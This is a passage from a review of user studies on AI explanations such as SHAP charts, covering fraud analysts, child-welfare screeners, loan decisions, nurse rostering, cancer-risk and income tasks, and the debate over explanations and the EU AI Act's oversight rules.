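The second experiment was closer to the analysts' real job. Half of the payments in the 2021 experiment were fraudulent, while the second used the real rate among reviewed payments, 15%. Analysts could also pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Each condition had 500 payments instead of 200 or 300. Two new conditions showed factors that the researchers had picked at random or knew to be irrelevant, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

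Amarasinghe and colleagues also measured mistakes in dollars. They counted blocking a legitimate $100 purchase as an $80 loss, since some customers pay another way and a few never return. They counted approving a fraudulent $100 purchase as a $300 loss. They divided the total loss by the revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in.

Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare. An analyst who approved every payment would have been right about 85% of the time, which beats every condition in the table, and would have stopped no fraud at all. With LIME, the analysts had the highest accuracy and lost the most revenue, because they caught only 39% of the frauds, compared with 49% when they had the score alone. (The differences in revenue between the explanations and the score alone could be due to chance.)

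The new measure doesn't explain why the benefit disappeared, because the explanations did not improve accuracy in 2022 either. The bigger change was that the analysts did much better with the score alone. In 2021 they blocked 25% of the frauds and 20% of the legitimate payments, so they could hardly tell the two apart. In 2022 they blocked 49% of the frauds and 12% of the legitimate payments. The explanations had looked helpful in 2021 because the analysts had done so badly with the score alone.

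Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate may have contributed. Analysts who are used to mostly honest customers will approve most payments, which works badly when half the payments are fraudulent. But several things changed between the experiments, and the 2021 result for the score alone rests on only 200 payments, so nobody can say which change mattered most or how much of the difference was due to chance.

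In the 2022 experiment, the score saved 28 seconds per payment. The recorded times included ten minutes for each payment referred to a senior colleague, and fewer referrals account for about 22 of the seconds saved. Explanations then added 6 to 16 seconds, perhaps partly because some analysts checked the listed factors against the payment details.

The analysts also said they were sure of 27–36% of their decisions with the three real explanation methods, compared with 24% with the score alone. They rated the information much lower when the factors were random or irrelevant, so they could tell these explanations from sensible ones, but this had no measurable effect on how much fraud they stopped or how much revenue they saved.

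Three analysts are a small sample, even if they were all the analysts available for this work. They also saw the explanations last in both experiments, so any effect of the explanations can't be separated from the effect of practice. Unlike at work, they got no feedback on their mistakes. With feedback, they might have learned when to take an explanation seriously.

### What child-welfare screeners saw in Sibyl

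In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied explanations in child welfare screening, where the stakes are even higher. When a teacher or neighbour in the United States reports suspected child abuse, screeners decide whether the agency should investigate. In the Colorado county where the researchers worked, a team spends five to ten minutes on a typical report. The county was introducing a model that gives each child a risk score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years.

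The researchers first gave 19 screeners and supervisors the score without an explanation. The teams tended to ignore it when it contradicted their judgement, and one team said it did not know enough about what the score meant to use it properly. The researchers then built Sibyl, which lists the factors behind a child's score, each with a SHAP bar that is red if the factor raised the score and blue if it lowered it.

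Thirteen screeners tried the tool on real case descriptions paired with artificial data. They called the list of factors helpful in 91.8% of their case analyses, and a "sandbox", where they could change a factor and see the new score, helpful in only 16.4%. They still found several things in the list confusing, and the researchers changed the display.

| What confused the screeners | What the researchers changed |
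|---|---|
| The list had more than 400 factors, many with little or no weight | It now shows the top ten, with a button for the rest |
| The child's age appeared both as a number and as several yes-or-no age bands, which could have very different scores | One entry now covers age, with the scores added together |
| Factors appeared as statements marked true or false, such as "Child has siblings: False" | The list now contains only true statements, such as "Child does not have siblings" |

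The model was a linear regression, which experts often call easy to interpret. This didn't help the screeners much, because they had trouble with the factors rather than the formula.

Rewording is less likely to solve a problem one participant noticed. Two parents' missing birth dates appeared as a large blue bar, and the participant could not see how missing dates could be protective. The bar may have accurately shown how the model used them. Perhaps the agency knows less about families with incomplete records and removes their children less often, so the model associates missing dates with fewer removals. The participant was right to be suspicious, but the chart could not show whether the model had found a useful pattern or a flaw in the records.

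Sibyl's labels probably make this harder. Zytek and colleagues call the factors "risk factors" and "protective factors" because screeners already use those words, and because a "positive contribution" sounds like good news when it means more danger. But to a social worker, a protective factor is something that helps keep a child safe, such as a trusted adult. A missing birth date does nothing to keep a child safe, yet it counts as a protective factor because it lowers the model's score. The familiar words make the list easier to read, but they also make it easier to mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the child.

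The screeners had a similar worry about the sandbox. They had asked for what-if information, but feared that people would take it as advice on how to make a child safer. The model's predictions reflect only which facts tend to go with removal from home, so they can't show what would protect a child.

Nobody knows whether Sibyl improved any decisions, because the data were artificial and the cases had no true outcomes to compare with the screeners' choices. The most common reason the screeners gave for trusting a prediction was that the score agreed with their intuition. Researchers found the same habit among clinicians.

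### Loan decisions with four kinds of explanation

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared SHAP with other explanations on a task with right answers. They recruited 288 people online, most with little experience of loan approval. Participants practiced on eight cases with feedback, then accepted or rejected eight loan applications. One group had no AI. A second saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation: SHAP bars, three similar applications, an if-then rule, or three counterfactuals. The AI was wrong about three of the eight loans.

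Cau and Spano expected SHAP to produce the most accurate decisions, but it didn't. They conclude that counterfactuals improved accuracy more, but the evidence that the two differ is weak. The odds of a correct decision were about 1.4 times as high with SHAP as in the baseline group without AI, and about 1.5 times as high with counterfactuals. Neither result met the strict significance threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set in advance (p = 0.035 for SHAP and p = 0.015 for counterfactuals).

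A later analysis separated the loans the AI got right from those it got wrong. Its estimates suggest that counterfactuals helped mainly when the AI was wrong, which is when people most need help. But this finding rests on three loans, and the analysis did not test one of the study's original hypotheses. Participants also rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than SHAP bars.

No display came close to solving over-reliance. Among everyone who saw the AI's prediction, 72–85% followed it on each of the three loans where it was wrong. The worst case was a bad loan that the AI recommended with high confidence. People also rejected correct advice, especially when the AI's confidence was low. Across the eight loans, they were right about 52% of the time, while copying the AI would have made them right 62.5%. Professional loan officers might do better, but this experiment did not include any.

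### Contesting a refusal

Unlike a loan officer, a refused applicant can't change the decision directly and may need an explanation to provide grounds for challenging it. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which experts in European data protection law judged explanations of a fictional bank's decision to refuse credit. Nine experts completed a questionnaire in the role of the bank's legal consultant, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

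The experts found SHAP difficult. One called the chart for a single customer "too difficult for me", and two thought such charts could mislead. They liked the global chart even less, because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. Several suggested plain written text for ordinary customers.

They were evenly split on whether the customer's SHAP chart would help someone contest the refusal. One comment in its favour was that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", since they would at least know where to inquire further.

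If the chart has a long bar for existing debts that the customer paid off last year, the customer can point out the mistake without knowing what a SHAP score is or which reference group the bank used, just as the nurse could question an estimate based on a damaged potassium sample. The customer only needs a readable list of the inputs that counted, with the values the bank had on file.

Other complaints need more. A customer who suspects discrimination has to know how the bank treats other applicants, and one person's chart doesn't contain that. The experts largely agreed that the customer's SHAP chart was inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. A customer who wants to know what to change before applying again is also poorly served, and may not realise it, since several people in the credit-score interviews tried to read that answer off the bars. (A later section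 covers the legal duty to explain.)

The experts were judging on customers' behalf, and no refused customer took part. Their views are good evidence that even educated readers struggle with these charts, but they can't show how often a real applicant would spot a mistake or win a challenge.

### A nurse roster in daily use

Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, studied a system that a 671-bed hospital in Taiwan used for six months to schedule 156 nurses. A model estimated how much work each nurse could take on, using 18 inputs such as fatigue, experience and recent overtime, and other software then built the roster. Nurses could view SHAP explanations on a dashboard, and all had a one-hour training session on using the system and interpreting SHAP.

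Of the 156 nurses, 82 (53%) looked at the explanations at least once per scheduling cycle. Average satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5 after the hospital introduced the system, and nurses who used the explanations more tended to be more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46).

The study had no control group. The researchers compared the first half of 2023, when managers planned the shifts by hand, with the second half, when the software did. The study still showed that around half of the nurses kept opening the charts during ordinary work, which no laboratory experiment could have revealed. The time spent on scheduling also fell from 32 hours a month to 6, a drop so large and sudden that it is hard to think of any cause but the software.

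The rise in satisfaction is much harder to attribute to the explanations, because the rosters improved at the same time. New nurses made up 27% of the staff, and their share of night shifts fell from 42% to 27%. The software also met more of the nurses' requests. The nurses might have been just as pleased with fairer shifts and no charts. The correlation doesn't show that the explanations raised satisfaction, since satisfied nurses may be more willing to explore the system, as Shia and colleagues acknowledge.

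They also suggest that the hour of training helped get nurses to use the explanations. It may have, but every nurse received it, so there is no untrained group to compare them with. The hospital could have learned more by introducing the charts in four of the eight departments first, with the same scheduling software in all eight.

Nobody tested whether the nurses read the charts correctly, and some of their survey answers give reason to doubt that they did. The explanations helped 122 nurses understand their shifts, by their own account, but only 82 looked at them regularly. And 100 said the explanations had shown them ways to improve their scheduling priority, which may be the same mistake as concluding from a bar on a chart that a patient's potassium should be lowered.

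The charts probably also left out much of the reason for any particular shift. SHAP explained the model's estimate of a nurse's capacity, but the roster also depended on staffing rules and colleagues' requests. To protect privacy, the explanations used only the nurse's own data. A nurse could therefore learn that low fatigue had raised her estimated capacity, but not that she was working on Saturday because two colleagues had asked for the day off.

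Managers still found the charts useful. One said there were fewer complaints about unfair schedules, and that "When someone questions an assignment, I can show them the SHAP explanation." Fewer complaints could mean that nurses now understand their shifts and find them fair, or that they stopped objecting because they could not argue with a chart. The study did not distinguish between the two.

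## Tests of better displays and of training

All the nurses in the Taiwanese study received the same training. Some experiments have compared groups given different displays or lessons, but mostly with online volunteers instead of professionals. An intervention can improve comprehension, decisions or only satisfaction, and few of these experiments measured all three.

### A chatbot that explains the chart's limits

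In the credit-score interviews, people often kept their misreadings even after seeing better explanations. Xuan and colleagues concluded that someone has to point out the mistake as well as supply the missing information. They took this idea from "refutation texts" in education, which state a common misconception, explain why it is wrong and then give the correct account. Their chatbot, Explanation Navigator, does much the same for charts, for example when a user looking at a SHAP chart asks whether paying more bills on time would raise Alex's score.

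1. A language model works out what the user wants to know.
2. It compares the question with a written entry about SHAP charts, which covers their purpose, how the software makes them and which conclusions they cannot support.
3. If the chart cannot answer the question, the reply explains why.
4. The chatbot then adds an explanation that can answer it, in this case a curve of the predicted score at different payment rates.

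The language model writes the replies, but ordinary explanation software computes the scores and curves, which reduces the risk of invented numbers.

Xuan and colleagues tested the chatbot online with 316 people, 71% of whom were less than moderately familiar with AI. Half saw SHAP charts and half saw curves. Within each half, one group had only the explanation and a brief note on what it shows, a second could also question a chatbot limited to the first three steps, and a third could question the full version. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The SHAP chart contained the answer to four of these questions. For the other six, the right choice was "cannot tell from this explanation".

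| Correct answers with SHAP | Chart only | Chatbot states limits | Chatbot states limits and adds an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the chart could answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Questions it could not answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| All ten questions, as reported | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |

Two of the reported totals don't match the rows above them. With four questions of one type and six of the other, the totals would be 44.3% for the chart alone and 71.6% for the full chatbot. The gain is about 27 points with either set of totals. People who saw curves improved even more on the questions their explanation could not answer, from 16.4% to 34.3% with stated limits and to 60.6% with the full version.

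The chatbot groups became better at distinguishing questions the chart could answer from those it could not, rather than just more inclined to choose "cannot tell". Coaching was a concern because people asked the chatbot about 12 questions each, most of which went beyond what the explanation showed, so they repeatedly read that it could not give them the answer. But people who had merely become suspicious would also have chosen "cannot tell" when the chart did contain the answer. People with the full chatbot got 80.4% of those questions right, so they chose "cannot tell" for at most 19.6% of them, compared with 65.7% of the questions where it was correct. People with only the chart chose it for up to 32.4% of the questions where it was wrong and 28.7% of those where it was correct.

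Participants may still have learned only a few specific points. The test covered the same few topics as the chatbot's written entries, so a participant could do well by remembering, for example, that a SHAP chart doesn't show what happens when an input increases. That would be enough for a nurse who uses one type of chart every day, but it might not help with an unfamiliar type.

The chatbot groups also took about 16 minutes to finish the study, compared with 10 for the others, and some of their gain may come from the extra time. Time probably doesn't explain the 16-point difference between the two chatbots, since people spent only a minute longer with the full version. No group received the additional explanation without the stated limits, so the experiment can't show whether the full version needs both.

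The participants' ratings barely reflected these effects. The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations. People who had learned only about the SHAP chart's limits rated it as less detailed than people who had seen the chart alone did. A developer who relied on these ratings might have removed the messages about limits, even though those messages had raised recognition of unanswerable questions by 21 points.

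The experiment is good evidence that lay people can learn what a chart leaves out. Participants were tested straight after the chatbot session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain lasted. (The cancer-risk, insurance and income experiments described below also took place in one sitting.) Participants did not decide whether to approve anyone or judge whether the model was wrong. They also had to ask questions, whereas a busy doctor who feels sure what a bar means has no reason to ask. Even with the full chatbot, people got about a third of the questions that the chart could not answer wrong.

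### Written sentences and background information

Sentences like those in the Dublin ALS tool might be easier to understand than a chart alone. Rago, Palfi and colleagues tested written explanations with 94 members of the public and 69 medical students in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024). The explanations were for invented patients whose risk of stomach or gullet cancer was estimated by QCancer, a British risk calculator. Each participant saw SHAP charts for two patients and, for two others, scores from a simpler method, Occlusion-1, as either a chart or text.

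Occlusion-1 changes one input to a reference value, leaves the others alone and reports how far the prediction moves. For one invented patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with difficulty swallowing, the model predicts a risk of 31.9%. Difficulty swallowing gets a score of 30.8 points, so without that symptom the model would have put her risk at about 1%. Being 65 instead of 40 gets 28.7 points. The six scores on her display add up to about 108 points, far more than her whole risk, because each one measures a change made on its own. Still, a reader might want to know what the model would have predicted if one fact had been different, and each score shows that.

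On a scale from 0 to 10, members of the public rated their understanding 0.8 points higher with the text than with the SHAP chart, and medical students rated theirs 0.7 points higher. The public also trusted the text more than the chart, but the students' trust in the two did not differ significantly.

Rago and colleagues tested objective understanding by asking participants to pick the correct description of the percentages from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Converted from the paper's odds, roughly 32% of the public and 24% of the students answered correctly for SHAP. For Occlusion-1, the figures were 24% and 39%, and only the students' 39% was reliably above chance. Neither group did significantly better with one method than with the other. Yet every explanation had come with a correct description, on the page just before the question. Most participants could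 name the most important factor in at least three of the four explanations, so they could find the longest bar without knowing what its length meant.

The text therefore improved reported understanding, but there was no sign that it improved objective understanding. The experiment doesn't show whether sentences are easier to understand than bars, because the researchers combined the text and chart versions of Occlusion-1 for the objective test. The correct description of SHAP was also rather abstract, so some people may have understood the chart well enough to use it but failed to recognise the definition.

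*ContextualSHAP* (2025) adds text written by a language model to SHAP charts. Lay people rated the charts as easier to understand with general text, and easier still with text adapted to the context. Experts saw little difference between the two kinds of text and preferred short explanations. The survey used five ratings of perceived understanding, which may provide little more information than a single rating would. In a separate study by Baer and colleagues, participants' five ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83), but none correlated above 0.24 with how well people predicted the AI's labels.

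Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, tested background information as well as ratings. Several of them worked for the insurer AXA. In a Paris laboratory, 80 people aged 18 to 35 advised Marianne, a fictional customer, about the price of her car insurance. Each fact about her had a card with its SHAP effect on the price. Some participants also got one or both of these additions:

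- *Context:* an introduction to how the system sets prices and how to read the cards, an actuary's note on how each factor can affect a premium, and a card stating that the model does not use gender.
- *Exploration:* buttons for sorting the cards, and pages showing what the price would be if one fact about Marianne were different.

| Version | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
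| Cards only | 14.4 | 3.65 |
| With context | 15.9 | 4.57 |
| With exploration | 14.3 | 4.27 |
| With both | 15.1 | 4.79 |

Both additions significantly increased satisfaction. Context also raised the number of correct answers by an average of 1.15, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The plausible range runs from no gain to more than two extra correct answers. Exploration did not improve scores, and the version people liked best did not have the highest score.

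The test was a little unfair to exploration. The extra pages show how the price responds to a change, which a SHAP bar cannot do, but the questions covered only which facts the model used, whether each one raised or lowered Marianne's price, and whether its effect might differ for someone else. Participants got no credit for learning what would make the insurance cheaper. Bove and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues found the reverse: letting people interact with a model improved their understanding but not their satisfaction.

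### The model's record on similar cases

Clinicians in interviews wanted to know where a model tends to go wrong. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested a display of a model's past accuracy on similar cases. They trained a model to predict whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, then trained a decision tree to predict where that model would be wrong. Each end point of the tree groups people with similar characteristics, so the display can show the model's accuracy for that group, for example 82.5%, next to its overall accuracy of 80%.

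The participants were 272 US adults recruited online. They judged 40 people's incomes and learned after each decision whether they had been right. The AI was right in 32 of the 40 cases.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

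*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by largely the same team, uses these results to give advice on medical software. It concludes that showing users a system's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing its record on similar cases did. No physicians took part in the experiment, and the evidence that the record helped is weaker than this suggests. Participants who saw the record did significantly better than those without any AI, but they made only about one more correct decision in 40 than those who saw just the prediction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group without AI was also a separate batch of volunteers, not randomly assigned, so it may not have been comparable with the others.

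*Beyond Confidence Scores* also describes the record on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was "wrong but confident", but the results in the original paper suggest the opposite. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight errors so that the record was below 80% in four cases, which gave a warning, and above 80% in the other four, which gave false reassurance. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, the odds that people followed the wrong prediction were about 0.55 times as high when the record gave a warning and 1.9 times as high when it gave false reassurance. With the confidence score, the odds were 0.6 and 2.8 times as high. The record may mislead people slightly less than a confidence score, but the difference was not significant.

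Whether such a display helps in practice therefore depends on how often it warns users when the model is wrong. The researchers set it to warn about half of the errors. In real use, that share would depend on how well the software can predict the model's mistakes, and their decision tree was only 66% accurate at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

Participants who saw the record did not report understanding the AI any better. *Beyond Confidence Scores* infers from this that people learn when to rely on a system through exposure instead of explanation. But all the groups saw the same number of cases and got the same feedback, so the experiment did not test the effect of exposure. A simpler reading is that people are more careful when they see a number such as 60%, even if they have no idea how the model works. Such a number would still be useful to a nurse, who needs to know when to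 check a prediction and may not need to know why the model is less accurate for certain patients.

An overall accuracy figure can help in other settings. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which showing the AI's accuracy helped people more than heat maps did. The AI consistently outperformed people in that experiment, so they gained by following it more often, and the accuracy figure gave them a reason to. In the income task, people were right 78% of the time without help, so learning that the AI was right 80% of the time gave them little reason to change their behaviour.

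Confidence figures do not always help either. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested several displays on RAVEN, a set of abstract visual puzzles. People solved 24.6% of the puzzles alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI's predictions. Adding explanations, heat maps or the AI's predicted probabilities made no significant difference. The group shown probabilities scored highest, but the researchers calculated that automating some of the decisions would have raised the score to 69.5%.

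### Making people think before they accept advice

An on-screen warning or explanation can't help users catch an AI's error if they accept its advice without examining the warning or explanation. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* cites an analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argue that users form a general rule about when to follow the AI and seldom analyse each recommendation and its explanation.

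Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that push people to think for themselves, for example by having them decide before they see the advice. The study recruited about 200 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants with these features followed wrong advice significantly less often than participants who only received explanations with the advice, but they also liked and trusted the system less. Satisfaction was a misleading measure here, as it was when people rated the SHAP chart after learning about its limits.

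The features worked best for people who enjoy demanding thinking. People who dislike it gained less, though they may be the most likely to accept advice without examining it. Workers who handle hundreds of alerts might also learn to click through the extra step.

Reducing over-reliance is not enough for a hospital, because a display that makes people stop and think may also lead them to reject good advice. Deciding first did not significantly change final accuracy in the skin-diagnosis experiment.

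Leaving out part of the explanation is another way to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. Both tasks have answers people can check, such as by adding up the lengths along a path. A doctor can't check a 45% risk of deterioration in the same way, so a partial SHAP chart might only give them less information.

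For medical images, software can give the doctor something to check. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested a display that retrieves other chest X-rays with the same diagnosis and leaves the clinician to judge whether they resemble the patient's. Clinicians became more accurate, especially radiologists who were unsure of their decision. This method probably depends on expertise, since similar photographs did not protect lay people from wrong advice in the skin experiment.

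### Lessons about models and about oneself

Hospitals could also teach their staff about machine learning. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, studied how teaching lay people about machine learning affects their reliance on models. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites their paper to support the claim that AI literacy shapes reliance.

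Such lessons could also make people rely on a model too little. In the antidepressant experiment, the clinicians most familiar with machine learning rejected nearly all the advice, most of which was good. Their knowledge may not have caused this, but a course that taught only the dangers of AI could have the same result.

*Knowing About Knowing* tested a tutorial that helped people judge their own ability more accurately. People who overestimated their performance tended to rely on the AI too little, and the tutorial helped them rely on it more appropriately. But it could make reliance worse for people who had underestimated themselves, perhaps because they became more confident and began to reject good advice. A hospital that gave the tutorial to all its doctors might therefore help some of them and make others rely on the AI less appropriately. Explanations of the AI's advice did not improve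 reliance in this experiment either.

Teaching people to read a particular chart is a more limited goal, and the chatbot experiment is the most direct evidence that it can work. Participants took the test without the chatbot, so their earlier session with it was in effect a lesson, and it lasted only about seven minutes. They were lay people reading about credit, so a hospital would have to find out whether a similar lesson helps nurses read a deterioration chart.

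It could do so by giving the lesson to a random half of the staff, then asking everyone to assess the same patients, some of them with wrong predictions. The test would need both cases like the damaged potassium sample, where the chart contains a clue to the error, and cases where every listed factor is correct but the prediction is still wrong. Staff who had learned to use the chart should catch more errors of the first kind without rejecting more correct predictions. Repeating the test a few months later would show whether they still remembered what the bars mean.

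## Arguments over showing explanations at all, and what regulators require

Some researchers think doctors should not see these charts at all. If they are right, better charts and training are not worth the effort. These researchers would rather test models more thoroughly, or use models simple enough to need no separate explanation. Lawmakers have mostly taken a different view, and several rules now depend on users being able to interpret a model's output.

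### Testing the model instead of explaining it

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that, for decisions about individual patients, current explanation methods are unlikely to achieve what supporters hope for: clinicians' trust, transparent model decisions and less bias. An explanation can misdescribe the model. Even when it is accurate, the doctor still has to work out what it means, and it does not show that the prediction is right. They would rely instead on validation, which means testing the model on patients it has not seen, including patients from other hospitals.

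The experiments in which doctors received wrong advice mostly support them, since ranked factors and ordinary heat maps did little to help doctors reject it. Validation also shows how often patients with a given score have the condition, which a bar chart of factors does not. Researchers had to follow thousands of patients to learn that 84% of those in the Sepsis ImmunoScore's highest category had sepsis.

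But 84% is an average, and the nurse with the damaged potassium sample has to decide about one patient. A model that passes every validation test can still give a wrong estimate if someone enters a wrong reading. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply more broadly to the critics. They see explanations as a way for people to keep control of the software, and argue that clinical validation alone cannot prevent a loss of control.

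Their reply is most convincing for models with many inputs. A nurse can't recheck 22 measurements for every alert, and a chart shows which ones to recheck. For this purpose, the explanation only has to point to something the nurse can check, not prove that the prediction is right. Even here, the software could help more directly, without anyone needing to understand SHAP, by warning that the laboratory had flagged the potassium sample and showing the estimate without it.

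Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, worry more about how explanations affect the user. A doctor who has seen one may feel that the model makes sense, even though its decisions are as opaque as before. They call this "ersatz understanding", as quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. Many of the people given the worst explanations in Baer and colleagues' experiment seem to have had this false sense of understanding. Babic and colleagues conclude that regulators should be wary of requiring explanations for black-box models, which are too complex to read directly.

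### What developers can do with explanations

These objections concern doctors using explanations for individual patients, and they are much weaker when developers are the ones using them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases.

A developer can compare explanations across many cases. In the respiratory-failure experiment, the model that treated old age as a sign of pneumonia produced heat maps that highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A doctor who sees one such map may take it for a glitch. A developer who looks at 500 maps and finds bones highlighted in most of the older patients has good reason to suspect that the model is using age, and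 can test this by comparing how often it wrongly reports pneumonia in older and younger patients.

Developers misread explanations too, and the impossibility theorems limit what anyone can infer from the scores alone. But a developer can use an attribution chart to form a hypothesis and then run the model to test it, which a doctor on a ward usually can't do. If developers find the model's faults this way, patients benefit even if no doctor ever sees the chart. So the usefulness of attributions for finding faults is a weak argument for showing them to doctors.

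### Models that people can read directly

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Rudin made the more radical proposal to use models that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a points score. She argued that any explanation simpler than a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would amount to the model itself. She also argued that when the data come in tables with meaningful columns, a carefully built simple model is often about as accurate as a complex one.

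The first premise fits LIME, which approximates the model with a straight line, better than it fits exact SHAP scores. SHAP scores can be correct for every patient, but they also give the user an incomplete account of the model, because they measure something narrow and leave most of its behaviour unknown.

The second premise depends on the task. Zhou, Luo and Du (2026), in *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, trained models to detect a thickened heart muscle from 11,692 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. With one set of measurements, a logistic regression found 89.2% of the cases and a collection of 300 decision trees found 87.8%. But the paper's percentages imply that the regression raised about 470 false alarms among the 9,434 normal recordings, compared with about 160 for the trees. A stricter cut-off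 would reduce the regression's false alarms but miss more cases.

This is not a fair test of Rudin's proposal, because a fair test would need a short model built to be readable, and nobody can read a regression with 782 inputs. Zhou and colleagues cite Rudin in support of their approach, but their best model is the collection of trees, which can have up to 19,200 end points, and they follow the practice Rudin argues against by explaining it afterwards with SHAP.

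A readable model solves the problem of faithfulness because the user sees the model itself, but people can still misread it. In the 200-person comprehension test, people also drew unsupported conclusions from equations and decision trees, and the child-welfare screeners struggled with the factors in a linear model. A formula also doesn't show what causes a disease. In the invented diabetes data, a readable formula would still treat a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. A readable model does let users answer "what if" questions. For example, a nurse with a ten-line scorecard can put in a new potassium reading and add up the points again.

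That ability could make up for some lost accuracy. Suppose a black box is right about 90 of 100 patients and nurses always follow it. A scorecard is right about only 86, but nurses who can see its workings correct 7 of its 14 errors and wrongly override 2 correct answers, so they make 91 right decisions. This gain depends on nurses catching enough errors, and the comprehension tests give little reason to expect that from untrained readers.

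Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, take a middle position. They accept explanations of complex models if developers test whether the explanations are stable and validate the models clinically, but they want readable models to remain a benchmark. A hospital could then see how much accuracy it would gain by giving up a model its staff can read.

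### When the factors match medical knowledge

Zhou and colleagues write that their SHAP results "validate our models' decision-making processes" and agree with established cardiology. With two of the three sets of measurements, the highest-ranked inputs were mostly changes in the part of the heartbeat when the muscle recovers, recorded from the left side of the chest. Cardiologists recognise these as a sign of hypertrophy.

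The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model learned from labels that cardiologists had assigned by reading the ECGs. Cardiologists who look for this sign will write "hypertrophy" on recordings that show it, and a model trained to copy them will learn to rely on it too. The agreement suggests that the model imitates cardiologists well, but it would occur even if the cardiologists were often wrong.

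They may well have been. Zhou and colleagues report that the traditional ECG criteria typically detect only 20–50% of hypertrophy cases, so doctors who used only those criteria would miss 500 to 800 of every 1,000 people with thickened hearts. A model that copied them perfectly would miss the same people, and its chart would still list all the right factors. Heart scans would reveal the mistakes, but the data set included no scans, as the paper acknowledges.

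A doctor could not learn from the ranking that the study also left out the 10,107 recordings in the data set labeled neither hypertrophy nor normal. The model therefore didn't have to tell hypertrophy apart from the other conditions in those recordings, some of which can alter the same part of the heartbeat.

Some of the rankings were surprising. With the third set of measurements, the top factor came from lead aVR, which Zhou and colleagues describe as often overlooked. They suggested a medical reason for the ranking and took it as a sign that the lead might be useful. If surprising rankings are read this way, no list of factors can count against the model, as with Passi and Jackson's managers.

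Zhang and colleagues propose rejecting any model whose explanations depend mainly on factors with no plausible mechanism. This is an improvement, since it is a check that a model can fail, but experts can think of a mechanism for almost anything, and the rule might reject a model for using something odd but helpful, like the breakfast information. Passing also doesn't mean the predictions are good. Their example is a model of *E. coli* infection in intensive care, whose main factors include age, sepsis and sedative use. Given one infected and one uninfected patient, it would rate the infected one as higher risk only about three times in four, which Zhang and colleagues call modest.

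Medical knowledge is therefore more useful for rejecting a model than for approving one. A pneumonia model that relies on bone density needs fixing, but even one that relies on the lungs must still be shown to work on patients whose diagnoses were confirmed by other means.

### What the EU requires

Most requirements in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. *Article 13* covers information from the supplier, *Article 14* covers human oversight, and *Article 26* covers the organisation that uses the system. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* weakened one of the Act's duties and postponed others, partly because the technical standards were late.

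| Article | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suppliers and users of AI support their staff's AI literacy | Already applies |
| 13 | Suppliers make the output possible to interpret and provide clear instructions | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | People overseeing the system can interpret its output correctly and override it | Same dates |
| 26 | The organisation follows the instructions and assigns oversight to competent, trained people | Same dates |

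Article 13 requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy and, "where applicable", to include information that helps users interpret the output. It doesn't require SHAP or any other attribution. A supplier that shows a SHAP chart would presumably have to state the reference group, because users can't interpret the bars without it.

Article 14 relies more heavily on users' understanding. Suppliers must deliver the system so that overseers can "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account the interpretation tools available. The article's remedy for over-reliance is to keep overseers aware of the tendency, but a doctor who is aware of it can still miss a wrong prediction.

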